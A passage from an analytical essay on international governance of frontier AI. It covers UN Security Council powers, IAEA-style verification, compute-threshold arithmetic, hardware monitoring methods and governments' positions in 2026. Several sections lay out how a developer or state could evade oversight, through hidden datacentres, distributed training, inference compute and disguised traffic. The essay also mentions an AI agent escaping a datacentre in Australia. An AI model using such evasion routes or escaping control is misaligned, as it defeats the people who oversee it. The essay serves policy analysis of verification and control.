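Altman made three requests of the Council, but he did not ask for the inspectorate that OpenAI had proposed in 2023 or any other new authority. Amodei did not ask for a new authority either, although verification on the scale he described would eventually need people to carry it out. Bengio asked for licensing of frontier AI, which Altman had supported in the Senate three years earlier.

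The requests were also narrower than Amodei's and Altman's other proposals in 2026. Amodei had asked for a US agency with the power to block dangerous models, and eleven days before the meeting he had called for the whole industry to slow down. Altman had proposed a US-led forum that could act as a check on the labs. At the UN, both promised that their companies would slow down if safety required it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), but neither asked the Council to limit how fast AI is developed.

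The chief executives had a practical reason to ask for less. The day before the meeting, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, so a proposal for an inspectorate would have failed. Amodei wanted democracies to agree on strict rules among themselves, but the Council also includes China and Russia. Rivals might plausibly accept tests and incident reports. Reuters quoted Altman making a similar point, that competing countries had sometimes come together "in the face of a powerful new technology".

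A less generous explanation is that these requests would constrain the companies very little. Altman told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone," but his requests would have left those decisions with the labs. Even if the common standards, quick reports and secure channels all worked perfectly, OpenAI would still choose which models to train and when to release them, though governments would know more about its choices.

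### What the Council can do

On paper, the Council has stronger powers than any other international body. Chapter VI of the UN Charter allows it to investigate a dispute that might endanger peace and recommend a settlement. Chapter VII allows it to give orders, impose sanctions or authorise force if it determines under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace. Article 25 requires all UN members to carry out its decisions.

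Those decisions bind governments rather than companies. The Council could not license a model as a US agency might, but it could require every country to pass a law. It did something similar after the attacks of 11 September 2001 with resolution 1373, which required states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. That resolution also created the Council's counter-terrorism machinery, which was still running 25 years later, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

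The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so in practice the Council decides what counts as one. In 2014 it applied the phrase to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which no government had started. France argued in September 2026 that frontier AI belonged on the Council's agenda because it makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to get, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That argument goes only a little further than the Ebola decision did.

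Deciding what to do next would be harder. *Aware but Unwired* points out that the Council was built to deal with identifiable actors whose conduct can be attributed to them. If a swarm of agents attacked a hospital in another country without anyone telling it to, the Council would have to decide whether to hold the developer's home government responsible. The report also considers the implications of AI for Article 39 underdeveloped. The Council is more used to dealing with weapons, and when it took up AI again on 24 November, the subject was drones and the changing nature of war, Global Issues reported.

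Any of the Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a resolution. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a decision on anything but procedure needs at least nine votes out of 15, with no permanent member voting against. An abstention doesn't count as a veto.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so the US government could veto any order that affected them. Its representative at the September meeting, Michael Kratsios, said that talks on AI must not "drift toward global governance". *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reported that Russia's delegate wanted states to decide on controls at the national level. Both countries would therefore probably veto anything resembling the 2023 inspectorate.

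The veto does not apply to procedural votes, which helps explain why the Council can meet on subjects it can't act on. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the five permanent members don't currently agree enough even to give AI a permanent place on the agenda or set up a committee on it. The Center recommended that the Council make better use of its existing tools, with regular briefings on AI and more attention to it in discussions of particular countries.

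### Which requests the Council could meet

Amodei's proposed ban on AI-built biological weapons suits the Council best. The Council could pass a resolution, modelled on Resolution 1540, requiring every state to make AI developers test for this one danger. National governments would enforce it, so it would not need a new international body, which Kratsios had objected to. The United States might still reject it, because it would have to regulate its own companies. But a government would find it more embarrassing to veto a rule about biological weapons than one about AI in general.

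The Council could also call on states to report serious AI incidents. A presidential statement would be the mildest way to do this because it isn't binding, but all 15 members have to agree on the wording. In September 2026 they were preparing one on terrorism, and Global Issues reported tense talks over its language on new technology. The United States and China had been discussing their own notification mechanism for AI incidents that affect national security, according to Borenstein and Peltz. Most of the leading developers are in these two countries, so their governments could do much of what Amodei wanted without a Council vote, but the other 191 UN members would depend on them to pass on any warning.

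The Council is less suited to common tests because it has no regular access to people who understand frontier models, one of the gaps *Aware but Unwired* identifies. It could endorse standards written by others, which might persuade some governments to adopt them. Governments and companies can open Altman's secure channels without the Council. Delangue's compulsory traces would need national laws, most importantly in the United States.

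The request for verification would test the Council's powers most. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Council created an inspectorate to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, and its inspectors had the right to go almost anywhere in the country. But Iraq had just lost a war and had no veto. The United States and China, where companies train most of the world's frontier models, can each veto an inspection of their own datacentres.

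## How would an international authority for AI work?

In 2023, OpenAI used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as its model for an AI authority. The IAEA calls its checks on countries' nuclear material "safeguards". By its own count, it applied them in 190 states in 2024 and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

### How the IAEA checks a country

A country signs a safeguards agreement and then declares what nuclear material it has and where. The IAEA has to judge whether the declaration is correct and complete. A country that reports every gram at one reactor but leaves out a second reactor has made a correct but incomplete declaration.

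Inspectors check for correctness mostly by stocktaking, which the agency calls material accountancy. They count fuel rods and containers, measure what is in them, and compare the results with the operator's records and the country's declared figures, as Nuclear Engineering International describes. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material between visits.

The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, that is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235, and the agency aims to notice within a month if that much goes missing (IAEA, 2025). Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

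Most inspections are routine and cover only agreed points in a facility, though some come without warning. Many countries have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places, typically with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples that may contain traces of secret work. The agency sought these wider rights after it uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq in 1991. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that the agency needed help from intelligence services and whistleblowers to find the programme.

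If IAEA inspectors find a violation, they must report it to the director general, who must tell the agency's 35-member board. If the board agrees, it must report the country to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*. The VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of non-compliance up to June 2022 (VCDNP, 2022). The agency cannot force a country to obey, so any serious punishment has to come from the Security Council or individual governments.

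Iran's case shows how much the process depends on consent. On 9 September 2026 the board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Council. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) described the move as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any sanctions. In November, Iran told the agency it would not discuss the inspectors' return while the United States was threatening to attack. According to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026), the agency had not seen the bombed sites since June 2025 and did not know exactly where an enrichment plant that Iran had told it about was located. North Korea went further in 2003 and left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which had obliged it to accept safeguards.

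### What an AI authority would count

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts an IAEA framework to AI. Under its proposal, inspectors would account for compute rather than electricity, which has too many other uses, or stored data and algorithms, which take up too little space to find. A group of several thousand AI chips is much easier to locate.

Anyone who owned or used that many chips would confidentially declare what they had and what they did with it. Inspectors would then have four questions to answer:

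1. Did the owner really train or run the models it declared, in the way it declared?
2. Do those models obey the rules, for example by passing the required safety tests?
3. Did the declared chips do any other large job?
4. Does anybody have a large group of chips that they haven't declared?

The table sets this beside the nuclear version.

| Step | IAEA | AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it | Large groups of chips and what they did |
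| Count | Fuel rods, containers, kilograms of uranium | Chips and the FLOP they performed |
| Inspect | Reactors, fuel plants, enrichment plants | Datacentres, chip factories and the models themselves |
| Search for what a country left out | Environmental samples, satellite images, intelligence | Chip sales, heat, power use, intelligence |
| Refer | To the IAEA's board, then the Security Council | Not settled |

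A laboratory can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, and the enrichment a bomb needs is roughly known. But nobody has an equally reliable way to measure how dangerous an AI model is. Baker and his colleagues set this problem aside and asked only whether an inspector could confirm that a model had passed a given test.

They also point out that a government that wants to cheat will target the weakest check. If an authority can account for every chip in declared datacentres but cannot find hidden datacentres, the government will build a hidden one.

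### The arithmetic of a compute threshold

A compute threshold tells the authority which projects to look at. Engineers estimate the compute in a training run with a simple formula, which Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also uses:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. For each token of text, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to learn from the error. A model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) and 10 trillion training tokens (10¹³) therefore needs:

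6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Whether a rule covers this model depends heavily on who wrote the rule. The table ranks the model alongside several real models and thresholds, using figures Rahman collected. The research group Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Model or rule | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Ban in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | above 10²⁴ |
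| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| The example model | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Extra safety duties in the EU's AI Act | above 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Transparency duties in California's SB 53 | above 10²⁶ |

If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, even OpenAI's flagship model of 2025 fell below California's threshold.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is hard to hide. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Then 10,000 chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ per second, and the run takes:

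10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 H100 chips. Each draws up to 700 watts, so together they could draw more than 22 megawatts, not counting cooling. Rahman writes that frontier-scale datacentres are too large and use too much power to hide from satellites and from people who monitor the electricity grid.

MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. An unregistered group of 16 would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so one such group poses little threat to the ban. But the treaty would also require monitoring of training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the same 16 chips would reach 10²² in 18 days. The authority would therefore need another way to learn about many of these smaller runs.

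Inspectors could use the same arithmetic for their version of material accountancy. In 30 days, 10,000 chips can perform about 10.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose their owner declares 6 × 10²⁴ for training the example model and 3 × 10²⁴ for serving customers. That leaves 1.4 × 10²⁴, or about 13%, unexplained. Some chips may have been idle, but that is enough compute to train a model that breaks MIRI's limit. Inspectors would need power records or similar evidence to tell whether the chips were idle or in use.

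### Why thresholds wear out

*The Closing Window* (2026) states that a training threshold can work only if advanced models require large, monitored groups of chips and any model that someone can train below the threshold is harmless enough to leave alone.

Better algorithms undermine the second condition. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in four years, and the 290-day run on 10,000 chips would take less than three days.

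*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. A regulator who wants to cover only the frontier therefore has to keep raising the compute threshold, while one who wants to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability has to keep lowering it. I don't see how a single threshold could serve both aims for long.

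Distributed training undermines the first condition. Developers can now split a training run between groups of chips in different places, linked by much slower connections than those inside a datacentre. Rahman's simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could pass several existing or proposed thresholds this way without owning any large datacentre. He recommends that registration rules also consider how much memory a group of chips has, and he recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing as well. *The Closing Window* adds that governments could require owners of smaller groups of chips to register, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each of these measures would bring more ordinary computer owners under surveillance, and a careful developer might still disguise the traffic.

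A model often does better when it uses more compute after training, called inference compute, to reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an ability that normally takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training but might take only 10²⁴ in a system that makes up the difference with inference compute. None of the threshold laws it reviewed attaches any duty to inference. A limit on perplexity would have a similar gap.

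*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests a partial fix with two thresholds. A rule could cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and also any model above about 10²⁴ that its developer had trained further to benefit from a lot of inference. That seems better than adding inference to the total, because nobody knows during training how much inference customers will buy. But the lower threshold would cover many more developers, and an inspector would have to understand how each one had trained its model.

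Thresholds are still useful for deciding whom to inspect first, but they are a poor way to decide which models are safe, so the authority would also need to test the models themselves.

### How inspectors could check

Ansari rated 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI by how close they were to working. The table combines several of these ratings with findings by Baker and his colleagues on methods that rely on people.

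| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns which chips | Near-term | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before it began |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term, using software | No information about what the chip is doing |
| Datacentre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Usable now | Takes many people, and they can't watch continuously |
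| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site does | Usable now for rough estimates | Other heavy computing can look like AI training |
| On-chip metering | How many FLOP a chip has performed | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | False declarations, secret projects | Could start quickly | Depends on whether people talk, and truthfully |
| National intelligence | Hidden datacentres and chip purchases | Already in use | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

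A registry is practical because few factories make advanced chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants made the relevant generations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that the key producers register their facilities with a central verifier. International inspectors would probably also point their own cameras at the chips in datacentres to see whether anyone added, removed or altered them.

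Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question, and the chip sends back an answer that only it could give. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Several servers together can narrow down its location. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, which is very cheap by the standards of arms control.

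The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends testing verification checks on those exports first. For example, an auditor could direct a live video tour of a foreign datacentre and ask to see particular chips. Export controls are a sensible place to start because a failure would embarrass an export office but wouldn't wreck a treaty. The checks can only detect violations, so someone would still have to act on them.

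Finding a chip is much easier than finding out what it is doing. In one set of experiments that Ansari describes, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Even at that accuracy, most alarms would be false if violations were rare. If inspectors checked 1,000 large computing jobs, ten of them secret training runs, and the software was right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it would catch nine or ten of the secret runs but also raise about 50 false alarms, so about five out of six alarms would be wrong. The experiments also involved cooperative users, and nobody had systematically tested the software against people trying to fool it.

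Newer work does test for concealment, but on a tiny scale. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 during various jobs, including training hidden within work that its user had declared as ordinary service to customers. The experiment used one chip on a test rig, whereas a frontier datacentre has tens of thousands. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, so far only a schematic design, that would sit on the line between a datacentre and the outside world and keep a record of the traffic that both sides could trust.

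On-chip metering would be the most direct answer. H100s already count the operations they perform, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, not to withstand an owner who wants to cheat. Alternatively, a second processor in a tamper-proof case could monitor everything going in and out of the AI chip. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If work had started in earnest in 2026, that point would come between late 2031 and 2034. Several of the company leaders who want an international authority expect superintelligence sooner.

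Ansari argues that the chips would not have to be unbreakable. A government with a good laboratory can probably defeat the protections on one chip, but defeating them on thousands without leaving marks is far harder. The protections would work like the seals on an IAEA container, which anyone can break, but not secretly. Chips that an authority could switch off remotely would offer stronger control but be much less popular, because most countries import their chips and would be giving foreigners control over their computers.

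Methods that rely on people need the least preparation. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), notes that a datacentre involves researchers, operators, hardware vendors and even air-conditioning installers. Any of them might talk to an intelligence agency or an inspector. Foreign inspectors would benefit most from whistleblowers, who could tell them things they could not otherwise learn. But a government can most easily threaten the people best placed to report its secret projects.

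Baker and his colleagues want to combine six layers of checks: features inside the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If three independent layers each had a 40% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The layers are only "largely" independent, however. For example, a state that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

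Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are optimistic that rules can constrain frontier AI in ways outsiders can verify and audit. They are probably right about large datacentres that a government has agreed to open to inspection. For a treaty between rivals, however, Ansari found that the most necessary verification methods were also the least mature, and Baker and his colleagues expected cheats to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress.

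### Four institutions and three stricter plans

A body that inspects datacentres is only one option. In July 2023 Ho and colleagues, including Bengio and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described four possible institutions. Later proposals mostly concern inspection and limits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes an International AI Agency combined with a treaty on chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" for AI development, modelled on the NPT and the IAEA.

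| Proposal | Main job | Would it inspect? | What could it limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI (Ho and colleagues) | Report on risks and opportunities, like the IPCC | No | Nothing |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) | Set standards and help countries adopt them | Perhaps | Depends on the standards |
| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | Develop or buy advanced AI and share it | No | Access, for countries that break the rules |
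| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Joint research, like CERN | No | Nothing |
| International AI Agency and chip treaty | Check national regulation | Yes | Chip imports, for countries without certified regulation |
| "Pause button" | Control compute worldwide | Yes | Training compute, through caps and licences |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Prevent superintelligence for now | Yes | Bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP |

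Most proposals from company leaders fit one of the 2023 models. Suleyman's scientific panel is a version of the Commission, and OpenAI's inspectorate is a strong version of the Governance Organization. Altman's 2026 forum would also set standards, but like the Collaborative, it would offer access to AI as an incentive.

Ho and colleagues saw problems with all four. A commission might become political, and would have little research to draw on. Standards usually take years to agree, while a frontier model can be out of date within a year. A collaborative that shared powerful AI widely would also share the dangerous parts. A joint safety project might not get access to the companies' best models, and could take safety researchers away from the labs where they were most useful.

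They were cautious about inspections because countries are less likely to agree to more intrusive monitoring, and they treated strict agreements between rival powers as a distant possibility. The chip treaty addresses this by requiring a country to accept regulation verified by inspections in order to buy the chips it needs. That works as long as a few friendly countries make nearly all the advanced chips. China is investing heavily to change this, and Ansari warns that the opportunity may pass before the on-chip methods are ready.

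MIRI's draft is by far the strictest. Its limit on training compute is lower than the amount used for DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, so it would stop companies from training anything like their current products from scratch. The other plans let frontier development continue under supervision. A government might accept MIRI's limit if it thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but it won't if it is merely worried.

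Governments may never choose a single design. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, describes the possibility of many overlapping institutions, each modelled partly on the IAEA, the IPCC, CERN or the UN's aviation agency. Some researchers would settle for shared norms, openness and regular contact between experts if strict verification proves impossible.

### Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

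Critics of the comparison often begin with the difficulty of detecting dangerous AI. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They could do so by measuring radiation, because the two missiles carried different warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent, since no measurement of a model would convince every expert that it is or isn't dangerous. People can also copy a model in minutes, because it is a file.

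Defenders answer that chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them as they count fuel rods. This is a good answer before a model exists. It is weaker once somebody has stolen or published the model, though a registry might still help to find the large groups of chips needed to run it on a huge scale.

Nuclear technology also has a clearer line between peaceful and military use. The reactor at Bushehr in Iran runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. By contrast, an AI model that can repair a company's software may also be able to break into it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that nuclear energy, too, has both peaceful and devastating uses, and that the existing system permits one while policing the other. Baker and his colleagues would apply rules only to projects with thousands of chips. This would leave most people alone, but the authority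 would still be inspecting some of the most profitable products in the world.

Those products belong to private companies, while the IAEA makes its agreements with states. I think this is the weakest objection, because a government that signs a treaty can pass laws binding its companies, and the IAEA already inspects privately owned reactors. But companies reasonably fear that inspectors will steal their secrets. One solution is a sealed computing system in which an inspector can run an approved test on a model and see only whether it passed. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried something like this with Anthropic, according to Baker and his colleagues, who expect that attackers could break the current versions.

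The history of nuclear control is less encouraging than the comparison suggests. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN an Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. No country could veto punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, so the plan failed, and in 1949 the Soviets tested their own bomb.

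An AI authority could easily fail in the same way. If the leading country keeps its advantage until every other country has accepted inspection, its main rival has a strong reason to refuse inspection and try to catch up.

Defenders of the comparison can point out that the failure wasn't final. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 with a more modest job, and the NPT came into force in 1970. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* accepts that the institutions it proposes may take years or decades to build, but argues that progress comes in steps and that governments have already taken the first ones. The difficulty is that it took 24 years to get from Baruch's speech to the NPT, and by then five countries had nuclear weapons.

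The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China still open only selected facilities to the IAEA, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The agency mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't building any. An AI authority would instead have to start with the leading AI powers, the United States and China. The INF Treaty is a closer precedent because it let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites. The two governments signed it in 1987, 41 years after Baruch presented his plan.

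## How have governments responded?

On 12 June 2023, three weeks after OpenAI proposed an inspectorate, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He added that only member states could create one. They had not done so by the end of November 2026, though twenty had asked the others to explore the idea.

Guterres supported a new body more than any particular powers for it. When the Security Council first discussed AI that July, he offered the IAEA, the UN's aviation agency and the IPCC as possible models. These organizations do very different jobs, from inspecting sites to writing reports.

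### Bletchley and the first answers

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in London six days before they signed the Statement on AI Risk. When it came out, he assured the public that his government was looking at the danger very carefully. In October 2023 he quoted its one sentence in a speech, but said Britain would not rush to regulate, arguing that it is hard to write sensible laws for something nobody fully understands. Sunak accepted the warning but not the licensing that Altman had recommended to the US Senate. Instead, he set up a government institute to test models and invited governments and companies to a summit at Bletchley Park.

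At the summit, on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They agreed to keep talking and to study the risks, but did not agree to any rules. A smaller group of governments, without China, also agreed with the leading companies that governments should be able to test new models before release. The companies could withdraw from this arrangement at any time.

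Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence, which Bengio chairs. The United Nations' transcript *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) records him telling the Security Council two years later that the report was the work of more than 100 independent experts, with a mandate from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The arrangement is close to the panel that Suleyman, Amodei and their co-authors had proposed a week before the summit, and it was the easiest of the company leaders' 2023 requests for governments to grant.

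President Biden went a little further than Sunak. In July 2023 he collected voluntary promises on safety testing from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In October he ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests, but he did not require them to wait for approval. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

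President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative called for risk-based testing and assessment of AI systems, and supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It also stated that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and opposed exclusive blocs and technological barriers. The last point was plainly about the United States, which had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China the day before.

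### An agency later, perhaps

Guterres asked an advisory body of 39 experts what the UN should do. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended in September 2024 against creating an agency at that point and proposed lighter measures instead, including a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. The experts thought governments might need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

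This was realistic about what governments would accept in 2024. But governments needed more than a decade to found the IAEA, so if they wait until AI is clearly dangerous before they start, the agency will probably be founded too late to deal with the risks.

The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. A month later, Guterres told the Security Council that they would connect science with policy and let every country take part. The panel has 40 members and, like the IPCC, cannot make anyone act on its findings. By September 2026, Bengio was one of its chairs. That month the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

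### Washington turns against the UN

The United States used to be more receptive to international efforts to govern AI. In March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI safety, which passed without a vote. That December it hosted a Security Council debate on AI. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, found the US tone then quite different from its tone less than a year later.

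The change was visible by February 2025, when about 60 countries signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. The United States and Britain refused, as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Britain's objection was nearly the opposite. Its government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security, and said it would sign only what was in the national interest.

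At the Security Council on 24 September 2025, the US representative said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". According to *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, a United Nations summary of the debate, he argued that broad overregulation would stifle innovation, encourage centralisation, and make it more likely that somebody would use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he thought were hindering progress.

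International controls on AI could centralise power. Large companies can afford to comply with rules more easily than small ones, and a dictator would be tempted to capture an agency that controlled the world's AI. But most of the proposals from company leaders would cover only a handful of frontier developers, and that part of the industry is already highly centralised.

The Trump administration did not oppose every kind of international check. The day before that debate, Trump had promised the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He was offering to use AI to check other countries' laboratories, not to let other countries check American AI.

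Russia doubted that the Council should be involved. According to the Stimson Center, it thought the Council would duplicate work on autonomous weapons and cybersecurity elsewhere in the UN. Several African governments wanted more international control, for reasons that had little to do with extinction. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister said Africa refused to be a "lab rat" for testing the technology. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, recalled what gunpowder and the slave trade had done to Africans. He wanted a global framework to limit the harm that a few countries and private companies could do with so much power.

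### What governments told the Council in 2026

When Altman and Amodei addressed the Council a year later, the US position had not changed. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he would leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). He called international oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). His main reason was the race with China, which he expected the United States to win if it was not held back.

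AFP's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reported that Trump also announced that the US government would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and hoped that the world would do the same. This makes American statements easy to misread, because when Trump's officials refuse global control of superintelligence, they mean any AI, whereas OpenAI's 2023 plan for superintelligence covered only future systems.

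Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about losing control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reported that he wanted each country to build its own ability to understand and use the technology, and said the United States was already taking steps to develop it safely. He told allies that his government wanted them to share in the benefits. This offers them American products, but no say in how American companies make them.

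National capacity is worth having whatever one thinks of the UN. A country with a good testing institute can find out whether a model helps people make weapons, but it can't do much about an agent that escapes from a datacentre in another country, as Australia found that summer.

Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, saw the executives' warnings as the best argument for acting. They "are telling us in stark terms that it cannot be left to them", he said, and he agreed (Borenstein and Peltz quote more of the speech). He wanted companies to be open about their systems and governments to be better prepared for accidents. He said safety and growth did not conflict, because he thought countries would get AI's large benefits only once regulation was in place. In 2027, he said, Britain would use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a single set of global safety standards.

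France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age, when governments had to regulate a technology to gain its benefits and avoid its worst effects. As 尚 and 谭 reported for Xinhua, he said that AI's capabilities should develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He was in effect calling for pacing, and Guterres had explicitly called for "responsible pacing" the day before. Barrot wanted countries to write the rules together at the UN. He did not have to explain how anyone would measure whether understanding was keeping up, a question Kaplan and Pachocki would be arguing about by December.

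China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also wanted shared governance, but for different reasons. He warned against great powers using their lead in AI for "digital hegemony" and said the technology should be "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China called for more cooperation on open-source AI and wanted technology companies to accept public oversight. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework.

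China has held roughly the same position since 2023, which suggests that it is more than propaganda. The position also suits China very well. China has a veto in the Security Council but might not get a seat in a US-led forum. Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, so they would gain if open models were more widely used. General support for oversight also requires little of a government until foreign inspectors request access to its datacentres.

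Russia agreed with the United States about the outcome but not about the reason. Its deputy ambassador said that keeping AI under human control was the way to reduce the risks, and that each state should decide for itself how to do so. He added that any international talks should be inclusive, strictly between governments, and based on consensus. The consensus rule would have let Russia block anything it disliked, and restricting the talks to governments would have excluded Altman and Amodei.

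Liberia, which had joined the Council in January for a two-year term, has no frontier developer to protect. Its ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, said that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and world stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council". He argued that the Council could not wait for a complete collapse before organising a defence, and that both too much and too little regulation would be harmful. A small state like Liberia has good reason to want the Council to act, because it would probably need help to investigate an attack by AI agents and to put pressure on the company responsible, whereas the United States can use its own agencies to investigate and can press the company itself.

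### The Finnish and Norwegian appeal

The strongest government call for controls that week was made outside the Council. On 21 September, two days before the meeting, Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, because both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. News reports and campaigners often mistakenly called it a declaration by 22 countries.

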